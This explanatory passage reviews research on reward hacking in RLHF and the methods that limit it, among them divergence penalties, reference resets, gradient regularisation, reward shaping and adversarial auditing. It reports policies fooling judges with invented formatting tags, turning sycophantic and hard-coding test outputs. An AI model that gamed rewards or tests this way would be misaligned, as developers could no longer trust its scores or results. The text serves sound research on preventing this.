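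The measured advantage of the chi-squared penalty over the KL penalty in language models is small. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies against a small reward model, used a larger one as the true reward, and chose the best strength for each penalty. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, against 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty, so either penalty prevented most of the loss of true reward. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is less than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27). The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and chi-squared worked over a wider range of strengths.

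For agents that act over many steps, whether a penalty compares actions or states can matter more than which divergence it uses. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a controller that gives insulin to diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which keeps its actions close to the reference policy's, and still push glucose far outside the healthy range. Training with penalties on the distribution of actions did not improve on the reference policy, while penalties on the states the policy reaches led to a large improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a language model writes a single response to a prompt, but they differ in long conversations and tool use.

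### Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty tied to the starting policy also blocks improvements far from that policy and slows training. For these reasons, some developers dropped the penalty in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics. In their 2026 study of gradient regularisation, Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as models trained without it and Kimi K2 as one trained with it.

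Reference resets are a compromise that keeps the KL penalty but makes the current policy the new reference policy every few hundred updates. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but not how far it moves over the whole run.

On paper this should make no difference. If the policy reached the exact optimum in every stage, each stage would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages the result would be

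π_ref(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y) / β ), normalised.

This is the best policy for a single stage with the weaker penalty β/k. In the three-response example, eight stages at β = 2 would end at the policy for β = 0.25, which gives the exploit 98% of the time. Any benefit of resets must come from how the policy changes during training, since the policy it ends at is no safer.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on the task of summarising Reddit posts, with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. The table shows the percentage of the policy's summaries that the gold model scored higher than the reference summary.

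| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resetting the reference added 8 to 16 points in three settings and nothing in the fourth, where the fixed reference already did well. This is consistent with the earlier runs on off-policy correction, where moving the reference point alone produced most of the improvement.

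Two checks rule out a weaker penalty as the reason resets help. With the smaller Pythia policy, no fixed β matched resets at any KL divergence. Dividing β by the current stage number while keeping the original reference policy worked better than a fixed β but still fell short of resets. In a direct comparison, resets and a suitably weaker fixed penalty led to similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 updates, as the formula predicts, but resets gave a clearly higher gold reward.

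Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens late in each stage. Just after a reset, the proxy reward rises quickly and the policy gradient grows. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the proxy reward becomes less sensitive to small random changes in the policy's parameters, and the reward model's loss on the policy's own completions falls. The next stage then starts from a policy whose completions the reward model scores more accurately. If this is right, a developer should keep training after the reward has stopped rising, even though this takes longer. Longer stages did work better, but the researchers settled on 200 updates per stage because 400 took too much compute.

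Resets made no consistent difference to direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. The win rate fell slightly for both Pythia policies and rose slightly for both Qwen policies. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that without a reward model there are no sharp peaks in the reward to avoid.

### From a small gradient to an accurate reward

If a shrinking gradient is what makes resets work, a developer could aim for small gradients directly. Gradient regularisation does this by changing the objective to

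average proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient of the average proxy reward‖²,

where γ sets the strength. The reference policy drops out altogether. What Ackermann and colleagues would like to subtract is the reward model's loss on the current policy's completions, but measuring that would take new comparisons after every update. They justify the gradient as a substitute by an argument in three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely change the average proxy reward.
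2. At a flat maximum, similar responses from the policy tend to get similar scores.
3. Similar responses deserve similar scores. A pair of near-identical responses with very different scores must therefore include an error, and fewer such pairs mean fewer errors of this kind.

The third step has an exact form. Suppose that two responses within a distance δ of each other differ by at most Lδ in true reward, and let P be the chance that a pair from the policy is that close and still differs by more than K in proxy reward. If K is larger than Lδ, the proxy's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

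2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P.

With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.13 times P.

The argument makes assumptions that don't fit language models. The second step assumes that the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, as a robot controller might, and that the proxy reward is smooth, meaning that its slope changes gradually as the action changes. But text consists of discrete tokens, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it in the language model's internal representation, where responses with similar meanings should lie close together. Even then, the third step can fail in mathematics, because one wrong digit can make a correct solution wrong while barely changing its meaning.

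The argument also has a gap, which they acknowledge. The bound shows that sharp peaks imply errors, but not that flat regions are accurate, because removing the sharp pairs lowers the guaranteed minimum of the loss and leaves all other sources of loss in place.

### The finite-difference update

Calculating the gradient of a squared gradient exactly would be expensive for a large network. Gradient regularisation approximates it by comparing the gradient at two nearby points:

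1. Generate and score a batch of completions, and calculate the gradient g₁ of the training loss, which is the proxy objective with its sign reversed.
2. Move the parameters a small distance ε along g₁, towards a lower reward.
3. Calculate the gradient g₂ there, using the same completions and scores.
4. Restore the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁) / ε.

The update is ordinary where the reward surface is nearly flat, because g₂ is close to g₁, but the correction is large where the surface curves sharply and the two differ. When γ equals ε, as in the mathematics experiments, g₁ cancels and the update uses only g₂.

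Strictly, the third step should use new completions, because the policy has changed slightly. But generating them would almost double the running time, and in a small test it also produced worse policies. Reusing the old completions avoids most of that extra time. Ackermann and colleagues found that generating a batch of completions for mathematics problems took 7.4 seconds on eight GH200 processors. The policy update took another 60 milliseconds without gradient regularisation and 150 milliseconds with it, so regularisation lengthened the whole cycle by just over 1%.

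### Results with reward models

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 policies of three sizes on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions for chat assistants. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the comparisons for the reward model and judged the final answers. The researchers tuned the strength of each method and stopped each run at its best win rate on the training prompts. The table shows the win rate against reference answers, in per cent.

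| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No restraint | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation came first at every size. Its lead over the KL penalty was under 2 points for the two smaller policies and 6.4 points for the largest. At the largest size, the researchers tried only one strength of gradient regularisation and two of the KL penalty, so extra tuning does not explain the 6.4-point gap. Resets did worse here than on summaries, falling slightly below the ordinary KL penalty at 1.5 billion parameters and clearly below it at 3 billion.

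Repeating the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with two more fine-tuned models and reward models showed that gradient regularisation had its clearest advantage with the less accurate reward models. With the most accurate one, the win rates were 42.4% for resets, 40.2% for gradient regularisation and 38.5% for the KL penalty. This fits the explanation, since a more accurate reward model should have fewer sharp errors to avoid.

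Training a policy on summaries with strong gradient regularisation brought the reward model's loss on the policy's own completions below its value at the start of training. Neither the KL penalty nor resets had this effect. This is some evidence for the theory, but it is not conclusive, because the loss could also fall if the completions differed more in quality and so became easier to rank.

The paper does not fully compare explicit gradient regularisation with resets on summaries. Its small tests of design choices used single runs of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The best win rate in these tests was 58.4%, well below the 78.1% the same policy reached with resets. The tests may have been shorter than the main runs, but they give no reason to prefer gradient regularisation for that task.

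### Results with rules and language-model judges

Ackermann and colleagues compared two sources of reward on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. One was a rule that checked the final answer. The other was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that rated the correctness of the policy's solution from 1 to 5, given the problem and the correct answer. Both also gave some reward for correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems, in per cent. The figures for trained 0.5-billion-parameter policies are averages of three runs.

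| Reward | Policy | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The rows for the rule support the developers who dropped the KL term, since the smaller policy did 8 points worse with the penalty and the larger one did about the same. With the judge, the larger policy ended far below its starting accuracy when the penalty was dropped. Unrestrained policies learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, and in the smaller policy's runs the gradient grew as this began. Gradient regularisation did best in all four rows, but the researchers had not tuned the strength of either method for these tasks, so a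 better-chosen KL penalty might have narrowed the gap.

A more reliable judge also helps, but it takes more compute. The smaller policy reached about the same accuracy with gradient regularisation and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge as it did with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no restraint on its updates. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes.

Even a correct rule can push training in an unwanted direction. On MATH, a set of harder problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained without restraint improved at every difficulty level for the first 250 updates. By update 1,000, its accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems had fallen from 15.2% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on the easiest fifth had risen from 87.0% to 87.9%. With gradient regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 15.4% to 16.2%, and final overall accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without restraint.

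### Flat but wrong

Gradient regularisation cannot help when a maximum is flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the method might even favour such a maximum over a sharper, correct one. It would then cause reward hacking, and a developer monitoring the gradient for signs of trouble would be falsely reassured by its small size. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this in their experiments and know of no reward with this property.

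Some known reward model errors may occur where the reward is flat. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer of one common kind, similar answers still get similar scores, so the reward is flat around a policy that writes only that kind of answer. The lists that took over the helpful answers in the ensemble experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues may be an example, since a general bonus for lists would raise the scores of many answers at once, but nobody has measured how flat the reward is around such answers. The strongest results for gradient regularisation come from the mathematics judge setting, where the errors were narrower and depended on particular strings, such as brackets and invented tags.

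## Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

If a reward model gives every list the same bonus, there is no sharp peak for gradient regularisation to avoid, but a developer who knows about the bonus can subtract it before the score reaches the policy. Several methods likewise keep the trained reward model and change the score that the policy receives. The simplest use only the score, while others use the features behind it or train a second network to judge whether the score is reliable. All of them require the developer to know about the flaw, have examples of it, or be able to see it in the scores or features.

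### Flattening high scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, work with scores alone. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), compares each completion with a response y_ref that the reference policy gave to the same prompt:

reward = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) ).

PAR uses the Bradley-Terry model, so its reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer the completion to a reference response. With several reference responses, PAR averages these probabilities.

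Suppose the reference response scores 1. A good completion that scores 2 receives a reward of σ(2 − 1) = 0.73, and one that exploits a flaw to score 7 receives σ(7 − 1) = 0.998. The exploit's lead over the good completion shrinks from 5 points to 0.27. There is also little incentive to push the score further, since raising the gap over the reference from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004 to the reward, compared with 0.23 for raising it from 0 to 1.

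The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so most gaps are near zero at first, where the sigmoid is steepest and the policy learns fastest. The sigmoid flattens at large gaps, where the scores are least trustworthy. In the experiments, the predicted probability tracked the win rate from a language-model judge up to about 0.8, a gap of 1.4 points, but tracked it poorly above that.

A bounded reward also helps the network that PPO trains to estimate the average score. Very large rewards make it hard to train, and its errors distort the advantages. Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too large to be useful. But the shaped reward arrives only once, at the end of the response, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed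 0.25.

PAR cannot correct a wrong ranking. For a given prompt and reference response, a higher score always means a higher reward, so the exploit above still gets a higher reward than the good completion. In the earlier example, the good, bland and exploiting responses scored 1, 0 and 3. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, their PAR rewards are 0.61, 0.38 and 0.91. PAR raises the best mean true reward at any KL penalty strength from 0.53 to 0.59, a small gain compared with the chi-squared penalty, which reached 0.83. If the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy still switches to the exploit.

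The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. After one pass over the data, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned model. The table shows how often it chose the policy's answers, adjusted for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
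| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% |
| WARM (averaged weights of five reward models) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. The comparison also somewhat favors PAR. Dividing all scores by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient β by that constant, so squeezing the scores into a narrow range makes the same penalty more restrictive. All these runs used a weak penalty of 0.005. In a separate test with raw scores, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, but the main comparison doesn't include a run with raw scores and a stronger penalty.

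When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rates of WARM and min-max rescaling declined, while PAR's held up. PAR worked as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten, but applying the sigmoid without subtracting a reference score worked much worse.

They then compared PAR with raw scores on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers. Under PPO, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with raw scores but not with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no reward hacking with either reward. PAR made less difference under GRPO. The Llama policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with PAR, while Qwen did slightly better with raw scores, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's smaller effect to GRPO having no value network to destabilise. Their version of GRPO also divides the advantages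 by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which undoes much of PAR's change in scale. PAR did little to improve the best result within a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so it matters less when training stops.

### Subtracting a known bias

A correction can change the order of two responses only if it uses something besides the score, usually length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve to the scores as a function of length, then subtracts the curve's value at each response's length from that response's score.

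*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this calibration on five reward models with best-of-n sampling. Across all AlpacaEval prompts pooled together, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models ended up scoring longer answers lower, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the one before calibration. On school mathematics problems, all five ended up scoring longer answers higher. The calibration raised the length-adjusted win rate for two reward models and lowered it for two others.

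An invented example shows how this can happen. A quick question gets answers of 50 and 100 words, and both score 1. A request for an essay gets answers of 500 and 550 words, and both score 3. Score and length are strongly correlated across the four answers, although length doesn't affect the score within either prompt. Fitting a straight line to score against length and subtracting it leaves the longer answer in each pair 0.22 points below the shorter one. Policy optimisation compares completions for the same prompt, so the correction introduces a bias against longer answers that the original scores didn't have.

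Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove the bias from the features instead. Their method, mechanistic reward shaping, has three steps:

1. Collect responses with and without the unwanted attribute, such as correct solutions and wordier versions of them.
2. Average the features of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
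3. For each new response, replace the features h with h − (p · h) p and pass them to the unchanged reward head.

They first measured the biases of five reward models. Four are recent and have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and one of them leads RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The fifth, built on DeBERTa, is older and much weaker.

| Bias | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
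| Length, recent models | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is wordy | −7.5 to −25.0 points | −3.0 to −6.4 points |
| Length, DeBERTa | Same | +34.2 points | +0.8 points |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | 9.4 to 30.6 points | −3.6 to 1.8 points |
| Position | Standard deviation of accuracy across answer positions A to D, in mathematics | 7.6 to 27.7 points | 4.3 to 16.0 points |
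| Sycophancy | Agreement with a user's wrong answer | 24% to 63% | No clean improvement |
| Model style | Average correlation between the score and the style of particular language models | 0.08 to 0.12 | No correction tried |

The recent reward models penalise wordy answers, probably because their developers trained them not to favour length. DeBERTa scored wordy correct answers above wrong ones 84% of the time before the correction and 47% afterwards, so its apparent accuracy came from scoring longer answers higher.

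The correction for uncertainty has a drawback. On mathematics questions that the best reward model answered correctly, it always scored the direct answer above the hesitant version before the correction, but did so only 60% of the time afterwards. On wrong answers, where hesitation is appropriate, it almost never scored the hesitant version higher before the correction, and did so 60% of the time afterwards.

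The correction did not work for sycophancy, because agreeing with a user is often right. In cases where one 8-billion-parameter reward model would otherwise have chosen wrongly, its agreement with users' correct answers to mathematics questions fell from 96% to 28% after the correction. Its agreement with their wrong answers rose from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with useful information, so a linear correction removes both. They expect the same difficulty with model style, which is mixed up with content in ways that depend on the prompt.

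Removing the directions for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 sampling, removing the length direction reduced the average correlation between score and length within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. Fein and colleagues estimated the length direction for this test from AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a developer may need new examples for each kind of task. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores.

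### Editing the reward head

The same correction can be made in the reward head instead, by changing its weights from w to w − (p · w) p. Each response gets the same score either way. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights. It also uses different examples, estimating the directions from pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

The pairs come from RewardHackBench, a test set built for the paper. It has 1,203 pairs of a sound response and a flawed one, covering 13 kinds of flaw. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Typical flaws are an invented court case, a missing part of a legal test, and the removal of words such as "likely". The other 419 pairs come from an existing general benchmark. Eight open reward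 models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters each ranked between 68% and 84% of the test pairs correctly, but one ranked only 21% correctly when the flawed answer had its caveats removed.

HARVE then edits each reward model as follows:

1. Use the training pairs to find the three or four legal flaws on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each of these flaws, keep only the pairs in which the flawed response scores higher.
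3. Subtract the sound response's features from the flawed response's, average the differences over these pairs, and scale the average to length 1.
4. Combine the resulting directions into a subspace, the set of all directions that mixtures of them can produce.
5. Replace the head's weights w with w − αPw, where Pw is the part of w that lies in the subspace and α sets the strength.

The edit requires no gradient training, and the edited model scores responses as fast as the original. The training set has only about 20 pairs for each flaw, so some directions are based on three misranked pairs.

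If moving along one of the directions used to add s points to the score, it adds (1 − α)s after an edit of strength α. At α = 1 the direction has no effect, which is what describing the method as "removal" suggests. Liu and colleagues chose values between 1.10 and 2.50, so every edited model deducts points for a direction that it used to reward. At 2.50, it deducts 1.5 times what it used to add.

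The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the eight reward models. The fine-tuned models were trained on the same 157 legal pairs, mixed with 785 general ones.

| Reward model | Flaws chosen for editing | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| Edited with HARVE | 86.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 |

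(The paper's text gives average gains of 21.1 points on the chosen flaws and 2.4 on RM-Bench, which is less than its results for the individual models imply.)

The gain on the chosen flaws is large and appears in all eight models, but accuracy on the other flaws fell in three. Almost half the total gain on RM-Bench comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model. RM-Bench is also not a fully independent test, because Liu and colleagues took it into account when choosing α. The fine-tuning was light and froze the reward head, the part that HARVE changes.

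Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on an edited reward model, so it remains an open question whether a policy would exploit the edit. A head that deducts points for missing caveats may also award points for adding them. That looks like an improvement on a fixed set of pairs, but a policy in training could learn to keep adding caveats.

### Training a second network to judge reliability

A fixed set of examples contains only exploits someone has already thought of. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the Hacker, to find exploits in a frozen reward model, and a small classifier, the Auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's features. The Auditor's output A is the estimated probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is r + λ · log A, with a KL penalty,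 where r is the reward model's score, so the Hacker must find responses that both score highly and escape detection.

The Auditor needs labelled examples. Preferred responses from the original preference data serve as the good ones, after a check against a measure of true quality for the task. Not every high-scoring response from the Hacker is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues select the suspicious ones with the product

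(1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine of the angle between two vectors in feature space, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G = 2. If C = 0.9, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred one does, and the product G(1 − C) is only 0.2. If C = 0.1, the product is 1.8, and the Hacker's response is a likely exploit.

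When the actual policy trains, the Auditor stays fixed and scales down the reward:

reward = r(x, y) · A^γ,

with γ = 2 or 3. For a score of 0.9 and γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps a reward of 0.71, while one with A = 0.21 gets 0.04. These are the Auditor's average outputs for genuine responses and exploits that the reward model scored almost equally. The formula only works for positive scores. A suspicious response with a score of −2 and A = 0.1 would get −0.02, more than a genuine one with a score of −1. Since the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point open, a developer has to shift or rescale the scores first.

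The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are percentages except helpfulness, which is a benchmark score. Sycophancy is how often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Test gaming is the share of programs that exploit visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected output.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
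| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining the reward model on the same exploits helped less than the Auditor did, so the Auditor's gain does not come from the new examples alone. Results were similar for two other language models and for a summarisation task in which PPO more than doubled the length of the answers.

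An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected length exploits fairly well, and vice versa. Transfer to and from test gaming was weak, with detection rates not far above chance, so code needs its own training examples.

The Auditor's good examples come from a dataset and its bad ones from the Hacker, so it may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart, though the better task results suggest it learned more than that. The Auditor is also imperfect and stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy could learn to exploit it too. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a deliberate attacker can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training, and it did so in their runs. The method never changes the reward model, but it is not strictly post-hoc because it uses preference data and checks of true quality.

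Monte Carlo dropout could show how reliable a reward model's scores are without a second network. It scores a response several times, switching off a different random set of the model's internal units each time, and the spread of the scores indicates how uncertain they are. A developer could then group responses whose scores differ by less than this spread and give each group a single reward, so that differences no larger than the noise would not influence the policy. The method would miss a bias that persists whichever units are switched off, such as a bonus for length encoded throughout the network, because it would produce little spread, just as an ensemble misses errors that its members share.

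### When a correction exposes another flaw

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. With the 8-point penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

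Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging makes answers longer, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty pushes the policy towards confidence. The reward model in this experiment was also among those that Fein and colleagues' survey had found to penalise wordy answers in mathematics, so a further length penalty may have been the wrong correction from the start.

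Tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule out such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four reference policies for the same corrected reward model. The test scores are identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. Yet training succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds with a new bias in another, and lowers or fails to raise the true reward in the other two. They also reviewed 30 published corrections for reward models and for direct preference training, and none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. They advise running best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two different reference policies, and tracking length, expressed confidence and sycophancy along with correctness, though a bias outside that list could still grow unnoticed.

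## Weighting updates by the reward model's uncertainty

A developer can correct for length or hedging because these biases are already known. For biases that nobody has thought to look for, the developer can instead estimate how reliable each score is and give less reliable scores less influence on the policy.

*RewardUQ* (2026) notes that an ordinary reward model's single score omits the uncertainty from learning on a limited set of comparisons, and sets out a framework for reward models that also predict upper and lower bounds. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains such a reward model for use with GRPO, which otherwise treats all the scores in a group as equally reliable. Both approaches are ante-hoc.

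Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out what a cautious developer should do with a full probability distribution over each response's score. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the reward to maximise is

−β · log( average of e^(−r/β) ),

where the average runs over the plausible scores r. For large β this is close to the plain average, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest plausible score. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The usual rules for combining an ensemble's scores are therefore special cases of one formula.

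A finished reward model provides no such distribution. AdvPO instead gets the missing information from the features of the training responses, BSPO from their wording, and SignCert-PO from the policy's own completions.

### Measuring how well the training data covers a response

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO. A reward model's features come from a language model trained on a vast amount of text, so they should generalise well. The reward head learns only from the preference data, so it is more likely to go wrong on unfamiliar responses. AdvPO therefore takes the features as given and treats only the head's weights w as uncertain.

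The uncertainty of the score for a response with features h is

U = c · √( hᵀ M⁻¹ h ), where M is λI plus the sum of h hᵀ over all responses in the preference data.

The matrix M records how thoroughly the training responses cover each direction of the features. The term λI adds a small constant in every direction so that M has an inverse, and c scales the uncertainty. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the training data consists of 99 responses with features (1, 0). M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new response with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1c, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of c. The developer inverts M once, before policy optimisation, and calculating each response's uncertainty then takes little compute.

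Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the score differs from the true reward by at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and does not give a usable value for c. The researchers therefore tuned c by trial and error, looking for a value at which the average uncertainty stopped rising during training while the proxy reward on validation prompts stayed high.

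The published formula also understates the uncertainty in the earlier example, where labellers never compared A answers with B answers. M adds up the features of individual responses, but the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in a pair. Suppose that A answers have a value of +1 in some direction and B answers have −1, and that the data has 1,000 pairs, each containing two A answers or two B answers. M then has an entry of about 2,000 in that direction, and the uncertainty of the gap between an A answer and a B answer is only 0.045c. No comparison gives information about that gap, so the bound cannot hold. A matrix built from the differences within pairs would have only λ as its entry there, and would give an uncertainty of 2c.

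*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty from the fine-tuned model's completions. The penalty measures how far a response's features lie from the average features of those completions, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. A developer could calculate it without the preference data, but it shows only which responses are unusual, not which differences the labellers judged.

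### Optimising for the worst plausible reward head

The simplest use of U would be to subtract it from each response's score, as some ensemble methods subtract a measure of disagreement. AdvPO instead looks for a single reward head that is as unfavourable as possible to the policy as a whole. Its objective is

max over policies π, min over heads w′, of: average of w′ · h over the policy's completions − average of w′ · h over reference responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

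The minimum is over all heads w′ for which (w′ − w)ᵀ M (w′ − w) ≤ c². These heads form the uncertainty set, which is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions that the training responses cover well, where w′ can hardly differ from w, and long in the others.

The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let g be the average features of the policy's completions minus those of the reference responses. The worst head in the set gives the policy a lead over the reference responses of

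w · g − c · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ).

With the matrix from the example, a head of (1, 1) and c = 1, a policy that moves one unit along either feature gains 1 point of proxy reward. In the worst case, it keeps 0.9 points if it moved along the first feature and none if it moved along the second.

The reference responses prevent excessive pessimism. They can be any acceptable answers, and Zhang and colleagues used the dataset's preferred responses in the gold-model experiments. Without them, g would be the average features of the policy's completions alone, and much of what those features record is common to every sensible answer. The worst-case head would use up its permitted change lowering the score of that common part, which doesn't help distinguish better answers from worse ones. With the reference responses, the common part cancels, and the objective becomes the policy's smallest plausible lead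 in reward over a known set of answers. Zhang and colleagues also show that the extra term pulls the policy towards the reference responses, assuming those responses have a positive true reward on average. Whether they do depends on where the reward's zero point is set, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine.

AdvPO is never more pessimistic than a method that penalizes each response separately. Suppose half the policy's completions lie one unit above the reference responses in an uncovered direction and half lie one unit below. Penalizing them separately deducts c from every completion's reward, while AdvPO deducts nothing, because any change to the head that lowers the first half's rewards raises the second half's by the same amount, so the average doesn't change.

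### The original AdvPO experiments

In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues used gold models with 13 billion parameters and proxies and policies with 7 billion, all of them first-generation Llama models from Meta or models built on those. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and responding to Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness. To provoke severe reward hacking, they mislabelled a random 30% of the training pairs and removed the KL penalty. U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three smaller reward models, together roughly the size of the proxy, followed the gap less closely, and on summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. The gold score peaked and then fell under PPO but stayed high under AdvPO.

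They then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs, on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it judged the pair a tie. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Dialogue, won | Dialogue, lost | Summaries, won | Summaries, lost |
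|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 18.0 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 39.0 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 | 30.5 | 74.0 | 17.0 |
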